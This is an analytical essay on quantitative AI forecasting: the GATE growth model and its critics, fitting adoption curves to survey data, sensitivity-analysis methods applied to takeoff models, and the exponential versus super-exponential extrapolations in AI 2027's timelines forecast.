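Epoch AI's model GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) replaces the one-off cost saving with a loop. According to the launch post, *GATE* (2025), investment buys computing power, which automates tasks and thereby raises output, and part of that output is reinvested.

**Investment.** An imaginary planner divides world output between consumption, ordinary capital and AI. The planner knows the future and chooses the split that gives an average household the most benefit over time. The cost of adding chips rises steeply with how fast the planner adds them.

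**Compute.** The money buys chips and pays for research that improves chips and software. The planner divides the resulting effective compute between training AI and running it.

**Automated tasks.** In GATE, the share of tasks that AI can do rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute between a threshold and full automation. Full automation needs 10^36.5 FLOP by default, which is 10.8 orders of magnitude more than the largest training run at the start of 2025 (5 × 10²⁵ FLOP). The FLOP gap fraction, 55% by default, is the share of that distance that lies between the threshold and full automation. It puts the threshold 5.9 orders of magnitude below full automation, at roughly 10^30.6 FLOP. Letting AI think for longer can substitute for up to 2.5 orders of magnitude of training compute. Counting that substitution, the simulation starts only about 2.4 orders of magnitude below the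 threshold, which helps explain why so much happens in the first few years.

Replacing one human worker for a year takes from 10¹⁵ FLOP for the easiest task to 10²⁴ for the hardest. The 10²⁸ FLOP available at the start would be enough for 10,000 AI workers at the hardest task or ten trillion at the easiest, so AI labour for an easy task is practically unlimited once AI can do it.

The tasks that still need people then hold everything else back. GATE combines the labour on all tasks with

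T = (average of Tᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where Tᵢ is the labour on task i, human or AI, and ρ is the substitution parameter. The further ρ is below zero, the less an abundance of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. Output is then T^0.65 × K^0.35, where K is ordinary capital.

Suppose AI labour becomes unlimited on 30% of tasks, starting from no automation, while capital stays the same. Output rises by at most:

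| | Displaced workers move to other tasks | Displaced workers do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Default (ρ = −0.65) | 80% | 43% |
| Tightest value in Epoch AI's range (ρ = −5) | 32% | 5% |

Even the 5% is over seven times Acemoglu's total, mainly because he assumes a modest saving on a few tasks, while GATE assumes unlimited labour on many. The table also shows that the results depend heavily on what displaced workers do. By default, GATE assumes they move to other jobs instantly and at no cost, so automation adds to output through both the AI workers and the people they displace.

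**Reinvestment.** The planner puts some of the extra output into more chips and research, and the loop starts again.

GATE's loop has no step for adoption. As soon as AI can do a task at an acceptable running cost, the economy uses it, with no delay for rewriting contracts, retraining staff or persuading regulators. GATE models diffusion only through the time it takes to build compute, and users can't add an adoption delay because the model has no parameter for one.

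### The defaults and their grounds

Epoch AI explains every default in its documentation. These are the main ones:

| Parameter | Default | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute for full automation | 10^36.5 FLOP | Cotra's comparison with the brain and evolution; range 10³³ to 10⁴¹ |
| FLOP gap fraction | 55% | Studies that expect substantial automation within a decade; "weak evidence" |
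| Running cost of the easiest task | 10¹⁵ FLOP a year | Early software that read printed characters |
| Running cost of the hardest task | 10²⁴ FLOP a year | An estimate for the human brain, raised by one to two orders of magnitude |
| Returns to hardware research | 5.2 | Data on graphics chips from 2006 to 2022, from Davidson |
| Returns to software research | 1.25 | Studies that found values from 0.5 to 3, and an estimate from Davidson |
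| Growth of software efficiency | 70% a year | Measured progress on benchmarks, slowed by judgement |
| Limit on software efficiency | 10,000 times today's | Several very rough arguments; range 100 to 10¹² |
| Substitution parameter ρ | −0.65 | Published estimates for whole economies |
| Discount rate on consumption | 5% a year | Rates that developed countries use, 3% to 7% |
| AI investment at the start | $200 billion a year | Spending by large AI firms in 2024 |

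The economic parameters mostly come from published research, but researchers measured them in economies without anything like GATE's automation. According to Epoch AI, the parameters that matter most are the training requirement, the FLOP gap fraction and the returns to research, and its evidence for the first two is especially thin. For software, Epoch AI calculates a mean of 2 in its documentation but uses a default of 1.25, close to the geometric mean of 0.5 and 3. It doesn't say why it preferred the lower figure, and the difference is large in models of this kind.

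### Growth of 23% in 2027

With these defaults, GATE predicts that the world economy will grow by 23% in 2027, compared with a recent average of about 3% a year. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, written for Epoch AI, Potlogea and Ho (2025) call the 23% figure "extremely unlikely" to be correct. So the default here is not the makers' best guess, and Epoch AI describes GATE's results as conditional forecasts that show broad patterns.

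In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Benzell and Fradkin put the chance of such growth at about one in a thousand, both before and after reading the paper. Benzell reasoned that if perfect AI arrived tomorrow, it could take over perhaps the quarter of work that people can do remotely. It would have to automate all of that work by 2027 to bring growth near 20%, because nobody could build enough robots in time to do the rest.

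They also found the sliders' ranges too narrow. Benzell entered the most pessimistic values the website accepted and still got 10% growth by 2030, so a user who expects no takeoff could not enter that view with those sliders. Changing the FLOP gap fraction from 55% to 40% delayed the surge by a year, which made Fradkin suspicious because "no one has a clue" about the fraction's true value.

Several of their objections are about GATE's economics. GATE assumes that any two tasks substitute for each other equally well, so hedge-trimming can replace bus-driving as easily as washing hair can replace cutting it. Its planner chooses the world's savings rate, which Benzell would rather set himself. The model also leaves out AI inventions that would make ordinary capital more productive, which makes its forecast too low. Another objection is that GATE's starting point of 10% of tasks already automated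 has no basis, but the documentation derives it from the share of world output spent on running computers.

The economist Ben Golub, in a review for Epoch AI, praises GATE's treatment of hardware and software. His main worry is that GATE keeps ρ constant. AI that does routine work for an experienced professional makes her more valuable today, but later versions may replace her, so the relation between human and AI labour could change completely during a simulation. He also suggests adding taxes and subsidies. Investment might be too low because firms don't capture all the benefits of their research, or too high because others bear some of the risks.

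Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks the model is too conservative. He says it effectively leaves out AI that is faster or better than people, and that its 95th-percentile scenario is much less aggressive than his own median. He asked for presets closer to his views.

Potlogea and Ho reply mainly with three add-ons, which are off by default. One reduces the incentive to invest in research, one makes investors unsure how much AI can automate, and one stops displaced workers from taking up other tasks. With all three on, GATE still predicts 12% growth once AI can do 40% of tasks, and explosive growth (over 30% a year) near full automation. That run kept ρ at −0.65, so it didn't combine immobile workers with the tightest bottleneck, the combination that reduced the 80% to 5% in the earlier example.

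They left the add-ons off because adding obstacles until the forecast looks sensible would force the model towards a chosen answer. That is a reasonable worry about delays that a modeller picks in order to lower the 23%. But if adoption surveys or the history of electricity support a delay, the modeller should include it, whatever it does to the result.

Potlogea and Ho also take some comfort in being criticised from both sides. This is weak evidence for a middle position, because the two sides criticise different parts of the model and both may be right. AI research may speed up faster than GATE allows, as Greenblatt argues, and the results may still take years to affect output, as the economists argue.

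GATE's investment figures can already be checked against actual spending. Its optimal AI investment for 2025 was about $25 trillion, nearly a quarter of world output. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, the biggest American spenders, invested about $410 billion that year and planned about $725 billion for 2026, as Tom's Hardware reported in 2026. Even if the rest of the world had together matched their 2025 spending, the total would have been about 3% of GATE's figure. Turning on two of the add-ons lowers the initial share of world output invested from 24% to 15%, which is still many times too high.

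In GATE, growth in 2027 comes from investment in chips and research in the preceding years. The world invested less than in the model, so even someone who accepts every equation has no reason to expect 23% growth that year. Potlogea and Ho conclude that the world probably invests too little in AI. Investors may instead expect adoption to take a long time, in which case the shortfall is evidence about the pace of diffusion.

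### Fitting an adoption curve

New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the remaining non-users get harder to win over. The logistic curve is the simplest equation with that shape:

a(t) = c / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here a is the share of firms that use the technology, c is the ceiling it approaches, k sets the speed, and m is the date when adoption reaches half the ceiling. The quantity ln(a / (c − a)) rises by k every year, so two observations and an assumed ceiling are enough to draw the whole curve.

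The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. The share answering yes to the same question rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok cited in August 2026. If every firm can eventually adopt AI, ln(a / (1 − a)) rose from −1.52 to −1.27, so k is 0.38 a year. Reaching 50%, where the logarithm is zero, would take another 1.27 / 0.38, or about 3.4 years. If only 60% of firms can ever adopt it, k from the same data is 0.45, but the curve flattens as it approaches 60%, so reaching 50% would take about 4.8 years.

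Both answers are much less certain than they look. The two shares are rounded, so the true rise could be anything from 3 to 5 points before any sampling error. The next table assumes that the two readings are wrong by equal amounts in opposite directions:

| True shares | Years to 50%, every firm can adopt | Years to 50%, ceiling of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 17% to 23% | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| 17.5% to 22.5% | 2.6 | 3.8 |
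| 18% to 22% | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| 18.5% to 21.5% | 4.6 | 6.5 |
| 19% to 21% | 7.1 | 9.9 |

Rounding alone could put the value in the first column anywhere from 2.6 to 4.6 years. An error of one point in each reading, which would be small in most surveys, widens that range to about 2 to 7 years. Errors can raise the value by more than they can lower it. A modeller could narrow the range by fitting the curve to every wave of the survey instead of two, provided the question stayed the same throughout.

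More data would help less with estimating the ceiling, because adoption curves with different ceilings look almost identical early on. On the figures above, adoption should reach 26.6% over the next eight months if every firm can adopt and 26.3% if only 60% can, a difference too small for any business survey to detect. For now, modellers have to set the ceiling by judging which firms have any use for AI.

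The Census figure also gives a sole trader the same weight as a multinational, although large firms produce much more of the output. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks), up from 27% a year earlier. A logistic curve through those two points, with no ceiling below 100%, reaches 50% about eight months after the second. The surveys' questions differ, so their results don't contradict each other, but a modeller estimating the effect on GDP should weight firms by output, which probably gives a faster curve than the Census count.

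### From use to output

A firm counts as a user whether it has rebuilt its operations around AI or only occasionally uses a chatbot to edit emails. In the same McKinsey survey, the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37%, while the use of agents in large firms rose by about half. Earnings are an imperfect measure of output, because competition can force firms to pass the gains on to customers as lower prices. Still, if wider use were quickly making firms more productive, the share reporting an effect should have risen at least a little.

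Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. People still have to decide what to build, test it and approve it, and users have limited interest in new software. GATE's ρ represents this bottleneck. With its default value, a 180% increase in coding would raise releases by 30% if coding were about a third of the work behind a release. The result is therefore compatible with GATE's ρ, but the lack of a matching rise in downloads suggests that even releases overstate what customers gained.

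There are good reasons to expect a delay as well as a gap. Fradkin mentions the productivity J-curve, the idea that firms first spend heavily on reorganising, which adds nothing to measured output for years, and benefit later. If that is happening now, today's flat earnings are weak evidence about the 2030s.

The three quantities fit into one short calculation. Take Aghion and Bunel's 6.8% as the gain once every firm uses AI wherever it pays. Multiply it by the share of firms on the adoption curve, starting from 22%, and optionally let output follow adoption with a delay of three years (an invented figure):

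| Assumption | Gain after 5 years | Gain after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Every firm can adopt, no delay | 4.4% | 6.3% |
| Every firm can adopt, 3-year delay | 2.6% | 5.5% |
| Ceiling of 60%, no delay | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Ceiling of 60%, 3-year delay | 2.4% | 3.8% |

The delay matters more than the ceiling after five years, but less after ten. The delay is therefore the main concern for a ministry planning its next budget, and the ceiling for one planning pensions. The calculation is crude because it treats all firms as equally large, counts the gains that current users already have, and assumes that AI's abilities stay within the 6.8%. But a user can dispute each number separately, which isn't possible in GATE.

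### Slow or fast

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slow diffusion in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the products developers build with those methods, and the adoption of those products. Methods can improve within months, but adoption moves only as fast as people, organisations and laws change. Where mistakes can cause serious harm, as in medicine, safety requirements slow adoption further. On this view, faster progress in methods does little to speed up the economy, because adoption is the main constraint.

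Electrification is the standard precedent. Early electric factories kept the layout of the steam age, in which every machine had to stand where one long rotating shaft could drive it. Productivity rose only after manufacturers gave each machine its own small motor and rearranged the floor around the work. According to Aghion and Bunel, that took about thirty years from the technology's invention.

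The precedent of the electric motor can also support a fast forecast, depending on the start date chosen. Aghion and Bunel count from the 1990s, when machine learning became prominent, and conclude that the gains should arrive within the next few years. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 would put them in the early 2050s. We can't tell from history which invention corresponds to the electric motor, so the analogy is much stronger evidence that the gains will be delayed than that they will arrive by any particular date.

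The case for fast diffusion is partly that, unlike with electricity, firms can get AI through computers and internet connections they already have, and its cost keeps falling. Firms also have a huge incentive to automate work, since workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, according to Potlogea and Ho. Fradkin adds that people limit a whole production process as long as they remain anywhere in it, so the big gains come when AI can do every step. Some processes may reach that stage long before AI can do every task in the economy. A new company could then run the whole process with AI and undercut the old ones, without having to reorganise existing staff.

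This argument depends on AI that needs little supervision, but today's adoption data come mostly from AI that needs a lot of it. Those who expect slow diffusion can also fairly reply that much output isn't open to that kind of entry. Fradkin himself lists housing, clinical trials and patients' willingness to let robots operate on them, and Benzell points out that growth of 20% or more would need comparable gains in mining and cleaning. Fast diffusion in software and office work and slow diffusion almost everywhere else seems more likely than either extreme. A model with a single adoption curve can't represent that, so it makes sense to use at least two, weighted by each sector's share of output.

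The main disagreement is whether better AI shortens the delay. If it does, a Monte Carlo simulation should draw takeoff speed and diffusion jointly. The Census question can provide some evidence fairly soon. If adoption keeps growing at the same speed, it should reach about 26% or 27% eight months after the 22% reading. If more capable AI had doubled that speed, adoption would be near 32%, and the survey could detect the difference.

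## Measuring how far results depend on the parameters

Sensitivity analysis identifies the parameters that substantially affect a model's result. A user who disagrees with a dozen of the defaults may find that ten of them hardly affect it. A Monte Carlo simulation on its own estimates how uncertain the output is, which Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019) call uncertainty analysis in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* offers both analyses for Davidson's takeoff model. It summarizes 10,000 random draws and compares the parameters' importance, though Epoch AI describes the comparison as "superficial".

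Davidson's formula for the length of takeoff, the gap divided by the speed, is a good test case because anyone can check the results by hand. In this example, the gap ranges from 1 to 8 orders of magnitude and the speed from 0.5 to 2 a year, the extremes of Davidson's three settings. Both are assumed to be log-uniform, which means that every doubling is equally likely, so the gap falls between 1 and 2 as often as between 4 and 8. They are also assumed to be independent, although Davidson paired a wide gap with slow progress.

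### One parameter at a time

The simplest method is to set every parameter to a middle value, move one across its range, put it back and move the next. Here the middle values are a gap of 2.8 and a speed of 1:

| What changes | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Only the gap | 1 to 8 years |
| Only the speed | 1.4 to 5.7 years |
| Both | 0.5 to 16 years |

The method correctly ranks the gap as more important, but it misses both the shortest and the longest takeoffs. It also does not show the interaction between the parameters, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Halving the speed from 1 to 0.5 adds one year when the gap is 1 and eight years when the gap is 8.

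The problem grows quickly with the number of parameters. Saltelli and Annoni proved this geometrically in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010). Rescale every parameter to run from 0 to 1, so that all possible combinations form a square for two parameters, a cube for three and a hypercube for more. Someone who moves one parameter at a time never gets further than half a side from the centre, so all her runs lie inside the largest ball that fits in the cube. That ball fills less and less of the space:

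| Parameters | Share of the space inside the ball |
|---|---|
| 2 | 79% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 5 | 16% |
| 10 | 0.25% |

The remaining 99.75% is in the corners, where several parameters are far from their middle values at once. Saltelli (2016) compares this to "total blindness" about what the model does when its inputs vary freely. The argument slightly overstates the method's coverage, because the runs lie on a few lines through the ball and leave most of it unexplored too.

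Varying one parameter at a time can be enough. If a model only adds up the separate effects of its parameters, those runs reveal everything, because changing several parameters together has no additional effect. Combinations of extreme values also matter less if those values are improbable. But takeoff models multiply, divide and feed results back into themselves, so a modeller would need a good reason to assume that interactions are small.

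Small changes to single parameters are still useful for finding errors. GATE's planner searches numerically for the best investment path, and the search can fail. Epoch AI advises users who get a strange result to change the parameters slightly and see whether the result changes a lot, which would suggest that the search failed.

### Screening

Screening changes one parameter at a time and repeats this from many random starting points. In the usual version, the computer picks a random combination of parameter values, changes one parameter by a fixed step, and records the effect. It then changes the next parameter without resetting the first. Once it has changed every parameter, it starts again from another random combination.

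The modeller then looks at the average size of each parameter's effects and how much those effects vary. In the takeoff example, widening the gap from 2 to 4 adds one year at a speed of 2 and four years at a speed of 0.5. A parameter whose effects are small everywhere can safely stay at its default. If a parameter's effects vary a lot, it either interacts with other parameters or has an effect that changes along its own range, and screening doesn't show which.

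Screening takes little compute. With 30 parameters, each starting point needs 31 runs, so 20 starting points need 620. A developer of the AI Futures Model said in the discussion below *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) that a run takes around a second. At that speed, the 620 runs would take about ten minutes.

### Dividing up the variance

Variance-based methods measure how much of the spread in the output each parameter accounts for. Their two standard measures are the Sobol indices. Write Y for the output, Xᵢ for one parameter and X₋ᵢ for all the others. The first-order index is

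Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

Here E[Y | Xᵢ] is the average output when parameter i has a given value and everything else varies. If this average moves a lot as Xᵢ moves, the index is high. It is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned the true value of Xᵢ. The total index is

STᵢ = E[Var(Y | X₋ᵢ)] / Var(Y)

The total index of a parameter Xᵢ is the share of the output's variance that would remain, on average, if someone learned the true value of every parameter except Xᵢ. It includes the parameter's interactions with others, which the first-order index leaves out, so the difference between the two indices measures those interactions. A parameter with a total index near zero can be fixed without losing much of the variance.

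Taking logarithms turns the division in the takeoff example into a subtraction, which has no interactions. The variance of the logarithm of a log-uniform quantity is (ln(highest/lowest))²/12, which is (ln 8)²/12 = 0.360 for the gap and (ln 4)²/12 = 0.160 for the speed. The total is 0.520, so the gap accounts for 69% of the variance of the logarithm of length and the speed for 31%.

Changing the ranges changes these shares, even though the equation stays the same:

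| Range of the gap | Range of the speed | Due to the gap | Due to the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 0.5 to 2 | 69% | 31% |
| 2 to 5 | 0.5 to 2 | 30% | 70% |
| 1 to 8 | 1 to 1.5 | 96% | 4% |

A sensitivity ranking depends on the ranges chosen for the parameters as much as on the model. If an overconfident modeller gives a parameter too narrow a range, it will seem hardly to matter, and if the modeller fixes it at a single value, it will seem not to matter at all. Anyone who publishes a ranking should publish the ranges next to it.

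The indices also depend on whether length is measured in years or as a logarithm. For length in years, the first-order indices are 62% for the gap and 29% for the speed. Interaction accounts for the remaining 10% or so, which raises the total indices to 71% and 38%. Logarithms suit someone who cares about ratios, for whom a change from 6 months to 1 year is as big as one from 8 years to 16. A government that needs time to pass laws might prefer years.

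These percentages also depend on the parameters being independent. Suppose the gap and the speed were perfectly linked, with a wider gap always coming with slower progress. The variance of the logarithm would nearly double, and each parameter would have a first-order index of 100%, because learning either one would reveal the other. The modeller could still report how uncertain the result is, but could no longer divide that uncertainty into a separate share for each parameter.

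Estimating the total index for a model without a neat formula takes many runs. The computer draws two long lists of random parameter combinations. For each parameter, it then makes a copy of the first list in which only that parameter's values come from the second list. The average squared difference between the results for the first list and the copy, divided by twice the variance of the results, estimates that parameter's total index. With 30 parameters and lists of 1,000 combinations, this takes 32,000 runs, or about nine hours at one second each, which is practical for the developers of a public model.

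### Searching for the combinations that matter

An index covers the whole spread of results, but users often care about one kind of outcome, such as a takeoff too fast for governments to react. In scenario discovery, the modeller runs the model thousands of times and marks every run that produces that outcome. An algorithm then looks for a simple description of the marked runs, usually a range for each of a few parameters. A common algorithm starts with the full range of every parameter and repeatedly removes a thin slice from one end of one range, choosing the slice whose removal most increases the proportion of marked runs among those that remain.

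In the takeoff example, about 8% of draws give a takeoff shorter than a year. These conditions describe them more or less well:

| Condition | Fast takeoffs it captures | Runs meeting it that are fast |
|---|---|---|
| Gap below 2 | 100% | 25% |
| Speed above 1 | 100% | 17% |
| Gap below 2 and speed above 1 | 100% | 50% |
| Gap below 1.4 and speed above 1.4 | 50% | 100% |

No single parameter identifies the fast takeoffs well, but the parameters together do. The modeller has to choose between a loose condition that catches every fast takeoff and a strict one that raises no false alarms. Someone designing an early-warning system would probably want the loose one.

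Scenario discovery starts from what happens in the simulations and works back to the parameters. Most scenario writers work in the opposite direction. The Centre for Future Generations, for example, chose its parameters by deliberation and then worked out what would happen in each story. Scenario discovery can find combinations of parameters that nobody thought of, as long as the model's equations allow them.

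### The AI Futures Model's sliders

One reader of the December 2025 post on the AI Futures Model called its many parameters overwhelming and complained of having to trust whoever had estimated them. The reply cited a basic sensitivity analysis on the project's website, which showed that some parameters matter much more than others. The five main sliders control the most influential parameters for both timelines and takeoff. The rest are in an advanced section, along with checkboxes that switch off whole features.

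The same reader later talked to the developers and summarised what the results depend on. The date of the Automated Coder is very sensitive to how much easier or harder each successive doubling of the time horizon becomes, to the present doubling time, and to the horizon required. The time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence is very sensitive to the taste slope, and several other parameters could extend it past six and a half years. One of these is how fast research would go with unlimited coding labour. According to the summary, this parameter's influence comes mostly from its range, which has a 90% interval of 2 to 201. Better evidence might narrow that interval and move the parameter well down the ranking.

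A slider can also affect a result indirectly. The reader noticed that changing the difficulty of later doublings from 0.90 to 1.00 lengthened takeoff from 2.7 years to over 4, although the parameter is supposed to matter only before the Automated Coder. Another participant suspected that a later takeoff was slower simply because compute would be growing more slowly by then, and tested this by delaying the Automated Coder in two ways:

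| Change | Automated Coder | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of later doublings raised to 0.99 | January 2040 | March 2044 |
| Present doubling time raised to 9.5 months | December 2039 | February 2044 |

Takeoff lasted four years and two months in both cases, so most of the effect seems to come from when takeoff starts. The participant added that the gradual automation of coding might contribute. A ranking of parameters would have shown that the slider matters for takeoff without explaining why.

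Kokotajlo's tests in the December post show that parameters interact. When he made the horizon grow at a constant exponential rate and changed nothing else, his Automated Coder arrived in 2034, five years later than before. When he also shortened the doubling time to about 4 months, it arrived in 2030. He doubted that he should hold the other parameters fixed, because changing the growth pattern changes what a given time horizon means, and therefore what horizon an Automated Coder would need. That objection applies to any method that varies parameters separately when their meanings are linked.

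The project eventually reduced its dependence on the most sensitive input, which was whether horizon growth will speed up. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that people disagree strongly about this, which can lead to "vastly different predictions". Partly for this reason, they added the methods based on coding uplift and revenue. They expect uplift to accelerate too, but the predicted date depends much less on that acceleration.

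In November the project used a method close to scenario discovery. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They kept the model's parameter ranges and discarded every run that did not match this figure. In the remaining runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. AI in these runs usually had better research taste in September 2026, typically equal to that of a median human researcher. Also requiring the runs to match a speedup of 1.2 in May moved the median date later, because it favoured slower growth.

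Filtering lets new evidence adjust all the parameters together, including the links between them. But even under Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive of the three, a speedup of 1.7 or more had a probability below 4%, so fewer than 400 of every 10,000 runs would pass the filter. Those runs would come from the edges of ranges that the forecasters had set with more ordinary outcomes in mind. The February date is therefore much more sensitive to where they set those edges than their original medians were. The forecasters also cite several simpler extrapolations, most of which give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, and these are probably more reliable than the filtered result.

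### Why a share of draws is not a probability

A model of how AI might evolve shows both how large interactions can be and how easily people could misread a Monte Carlo result. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, ask whether natural selection would favour AI systems that help people. In their model, a family of AI systems shares the same technology, and now and then a failure hits all of its members at once. People restore some of them, preferably the ones that were helpful. Helping costs an AI system some of its reproduction, but it also works as insurance. In the basic case, selection favours the following share of helpful behaviour, which can't go below 0 or above 1:

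share = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1)

Here p is the chance of a shared failure in each AI generation, c is the cost of helping, and s is how accurately people restore the helpful systems. The value of s must be above one half. If p is 5%, c is 10% and people never make mistakes, half of the behaviour is helpful. If s drops to 80%, the share falls to 18%.

The human population can keep growing alongside abundant AI only if the share is above some required level. Lo and Zhao wanted to know how often that happens, so they assumed a range for each parameter and drew 400,000 combinations for each of several scenarios. The failure probability ran from 0.1% to 5%, for example, and the required share from 10% to 90%. Selection favoured enough helpfulness in only 2.4% of draws. They then replaced the ranges with more favourable ones:

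| Parameter | Only this range made favourable | The other three made favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Required share | 5.5% | 88.9% |
| Accuracy of restoration | 10.4% | 62.9% |
| Frequency of failures | 11.9% | 71.9% |
| Cost of helping | 20.1% | 66.4% |

With all four favourable ranges, the figure is 99.7%. Adding up the four separate improvements would predict only about 41%, so changing one range at a time misses most of the effect. The ranking of the parameters also depends on how the others are set. The cost of helping has the largest effect when the other ranges are unfavourable, but poor accuracy lowers the figure most when they are favourable.

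Even perfect accuracy removes only the second term of the formula, so p/c must still exceed the required share. This holds in 13.4% of the original draws, so improving accuracy alone cannot raise the result above that figure.

Lo and Zhao warn against reporting the first result as "a 2.4% chance that AI evolves to be helpful enough", because they chose the ranges as illustrations. For instance, nobody has a record of shared AI failures from which to estimate p. With 400,000 draws, the random error is only about 0.05 percentage points either way, but drawing p and c uniformly instead of log-uniformly lowers the result to 1.5%, and other choices of distribution raise it to 3.2%. More draws would reduce the random error but not the dependence on these choices.

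The assumptions outside those ranges matter even more. The figure rises to 36.4% if people also reward helpful systems in normal times at the highest level Lo and Zhao tested. If AI systems can restore themselves even a tenth as well as people can, selection favours no helpfulness in 95% of the original draws.

The share of draws that produce an outcome is someone's probability of that outcome only if the parameter ranges and the links between parameters reflect what they believe, and they trust the model's equations. The AI Futures Project's forecasters intend their ranges to express their beliefs, but they still adjust the model's output before giving a forecast.

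### Would any plausible value change the choice?

Decision-makers need to know whether a plausible change in a parameter would alter their choice. A parameter can account for most of the variance in a simulation's results without affecting the decision. For example, if an emergency plan is worth its cost in both a six-month takeoff and a ten-year one, a ministry can adopt it without settling how long takeoff will last.

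Value of information puts a price on this. It is the expected result of deciding after learning something, minus the expected result of deciding now. Suppose a ministry can prepare for a takeoff shorter than one year at a cost of €10 million. If such a takeoff comes and it hasn't prepared, it loses €200 million. (These sums are invented.) With the ranges above, the chance is 8.3%, so waiting costs €16.7 million on average and the ministry should prepare. Better knowledge would sometimes save it the expense:

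| What the ministry learns first | Expected cost | Value of learning it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | €10.0 million | – |
| The speed | €4.6 million | €5.4 million |
| The gap | €3.2 million | €6.8 million |
| Both | €0.8 million | €9.2 million |

The speed accounts for only 31% of the variance of the logarithm, yet learning it is worth about 80% as much as learning the gap. This is because the ministry needs only to rule out a very short takeoff for this decision, and knowing either parameter is often enough to do that. A modeller who divided a research budget by variance share would spend too little on estimating the speed.

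This calculation needs probabilities that the people involved accept, and for AI futures they often don't agree on any. Robust decision making is a method for that situation. Analysts test several policies on a wide range of parameter combinations and calculate each policy's regret for each combination, which is how much worse it does than the best policy for that combination. They look for a policy whose regret is tolerable for nearly all combinations. Then they use scenario discovery to find the conditions in which it fails, change the policy to deal with those conditions and test it again.

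Give the ministry a third option, a standby plan that costs €4 million and lets it finish preparing in a hurry for another €12 million if a fast takeoff begins:

| Policy | Regret if takeoff is slow | Regret if takeoff is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare fully | €10 million | €0 |
| Wait | €0 | €190 million |
| Standby plan | €4 million | €6 million |

The standby plan has the smallest worst-case regret, and it has the lowest expected cost whenever the chance of a fast takeoff is between about 2% and 50%. Two advisers who put that chance at 5% and 40% can therefore recommend the same plan. An adviser who puts it at 1% would recommend waiting, so the ministry needs to examine her disagreement with the other two.

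The Centre for Future Generations similarly suggests that policymakers stress-test their plans against its five scenarios. Five scenarios can show that a plan fails under some conditions, but they are too few to show the conditions under which it starts to fail. Thousands of simulation runs can identify those conditions much better.

Robust decision making is also sensitive to which futures analysts include. If they judge policies by worst-case regret, a single extreme combination of parameter values can determine which policy is chosen, so someone who favours a particular policy may be able to get it chosen just by widening the range of one parameter. Analysts can guard against this by reporting which combinations determine the choice and asking people who favour different policies whether they find those combinations plausible.

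## Assumptions built into the equations

Sensitivity analysis usually varies the parameters but not the equation. Yet the choice of equation can determine much of the answer before anyone adjusts a parameter, as it did in the timelines model behind AI 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) used this model to estimate when a leading AI company would have a superhuman coder, an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply.

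### A curve that reaches infinity

The simpler of their two methods extends METR's time horizon trend. It starts in March 2025 with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, and the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 1.5 months of work, while Lifland said 10 years, partly because METR's tasks are tidier than real ones. At 2,000 working hours a year, those thresholds are about 10 and 16 doublings away.

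Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time stays the same, which is exponential growth, and a 45% chance that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Jurkovic gave these 50% and 40%. Both gave the remaining 10% to growth that slows down.

On the faster curve, if the first doubling takes T months, the second takes 0.9T, the third 0.81T, and so on. Call the total for n doublings S. Multiplying S by 0.9 gives the same list of terms without the first one and with an extra one at the end, so S − 0.9S = T − 0.9ⁿT, and

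S = T(1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.1

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ approaches zero, so S never exceeds 10T. If T is 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, a period that ends in December 2028.

| Doublings | Horizon reached | Exponential curve | Faster curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 16 | 8 years | 72 months | 37 months |
| 30 | 134,000 years | 135 months | 43 months |
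| Infinitely many | Infinite | Never | 45 months |

The two forecasters' thresholds differ by a factor of 80, which puts their dates more than two years apart on the exponential curve but only seven or eight months apart on the faster one. Someone who thought even Lifland's threshold was far too low could raise it to 134,000 years, which would push the date back another six months.

In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (June 2025), the computational physicist and blogger titotal worked out this formula and found that the horizon it gives for 2030 is a complex number, which is meaningless as a length of time. titotal accepts that a formula can be a fair approximation over a short period even if it eventually breaks down. But a curve with such odd properties needs good evidence, and titotal found very little.

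### Fifteen nanoseconds

A Reddit user ran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. According to titotal, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

Starting that low adds about 36 doublings. These take 13 years on the exponential curve, but the faster curve fits all its doublings into the same 45 months, so it reaches Jurkovic's threshold after just under 45 months instead of 29. Because the simulation mixes both kinds of run, the exponential runs moved the median years later, while the faster ones kept a peak in the near future.

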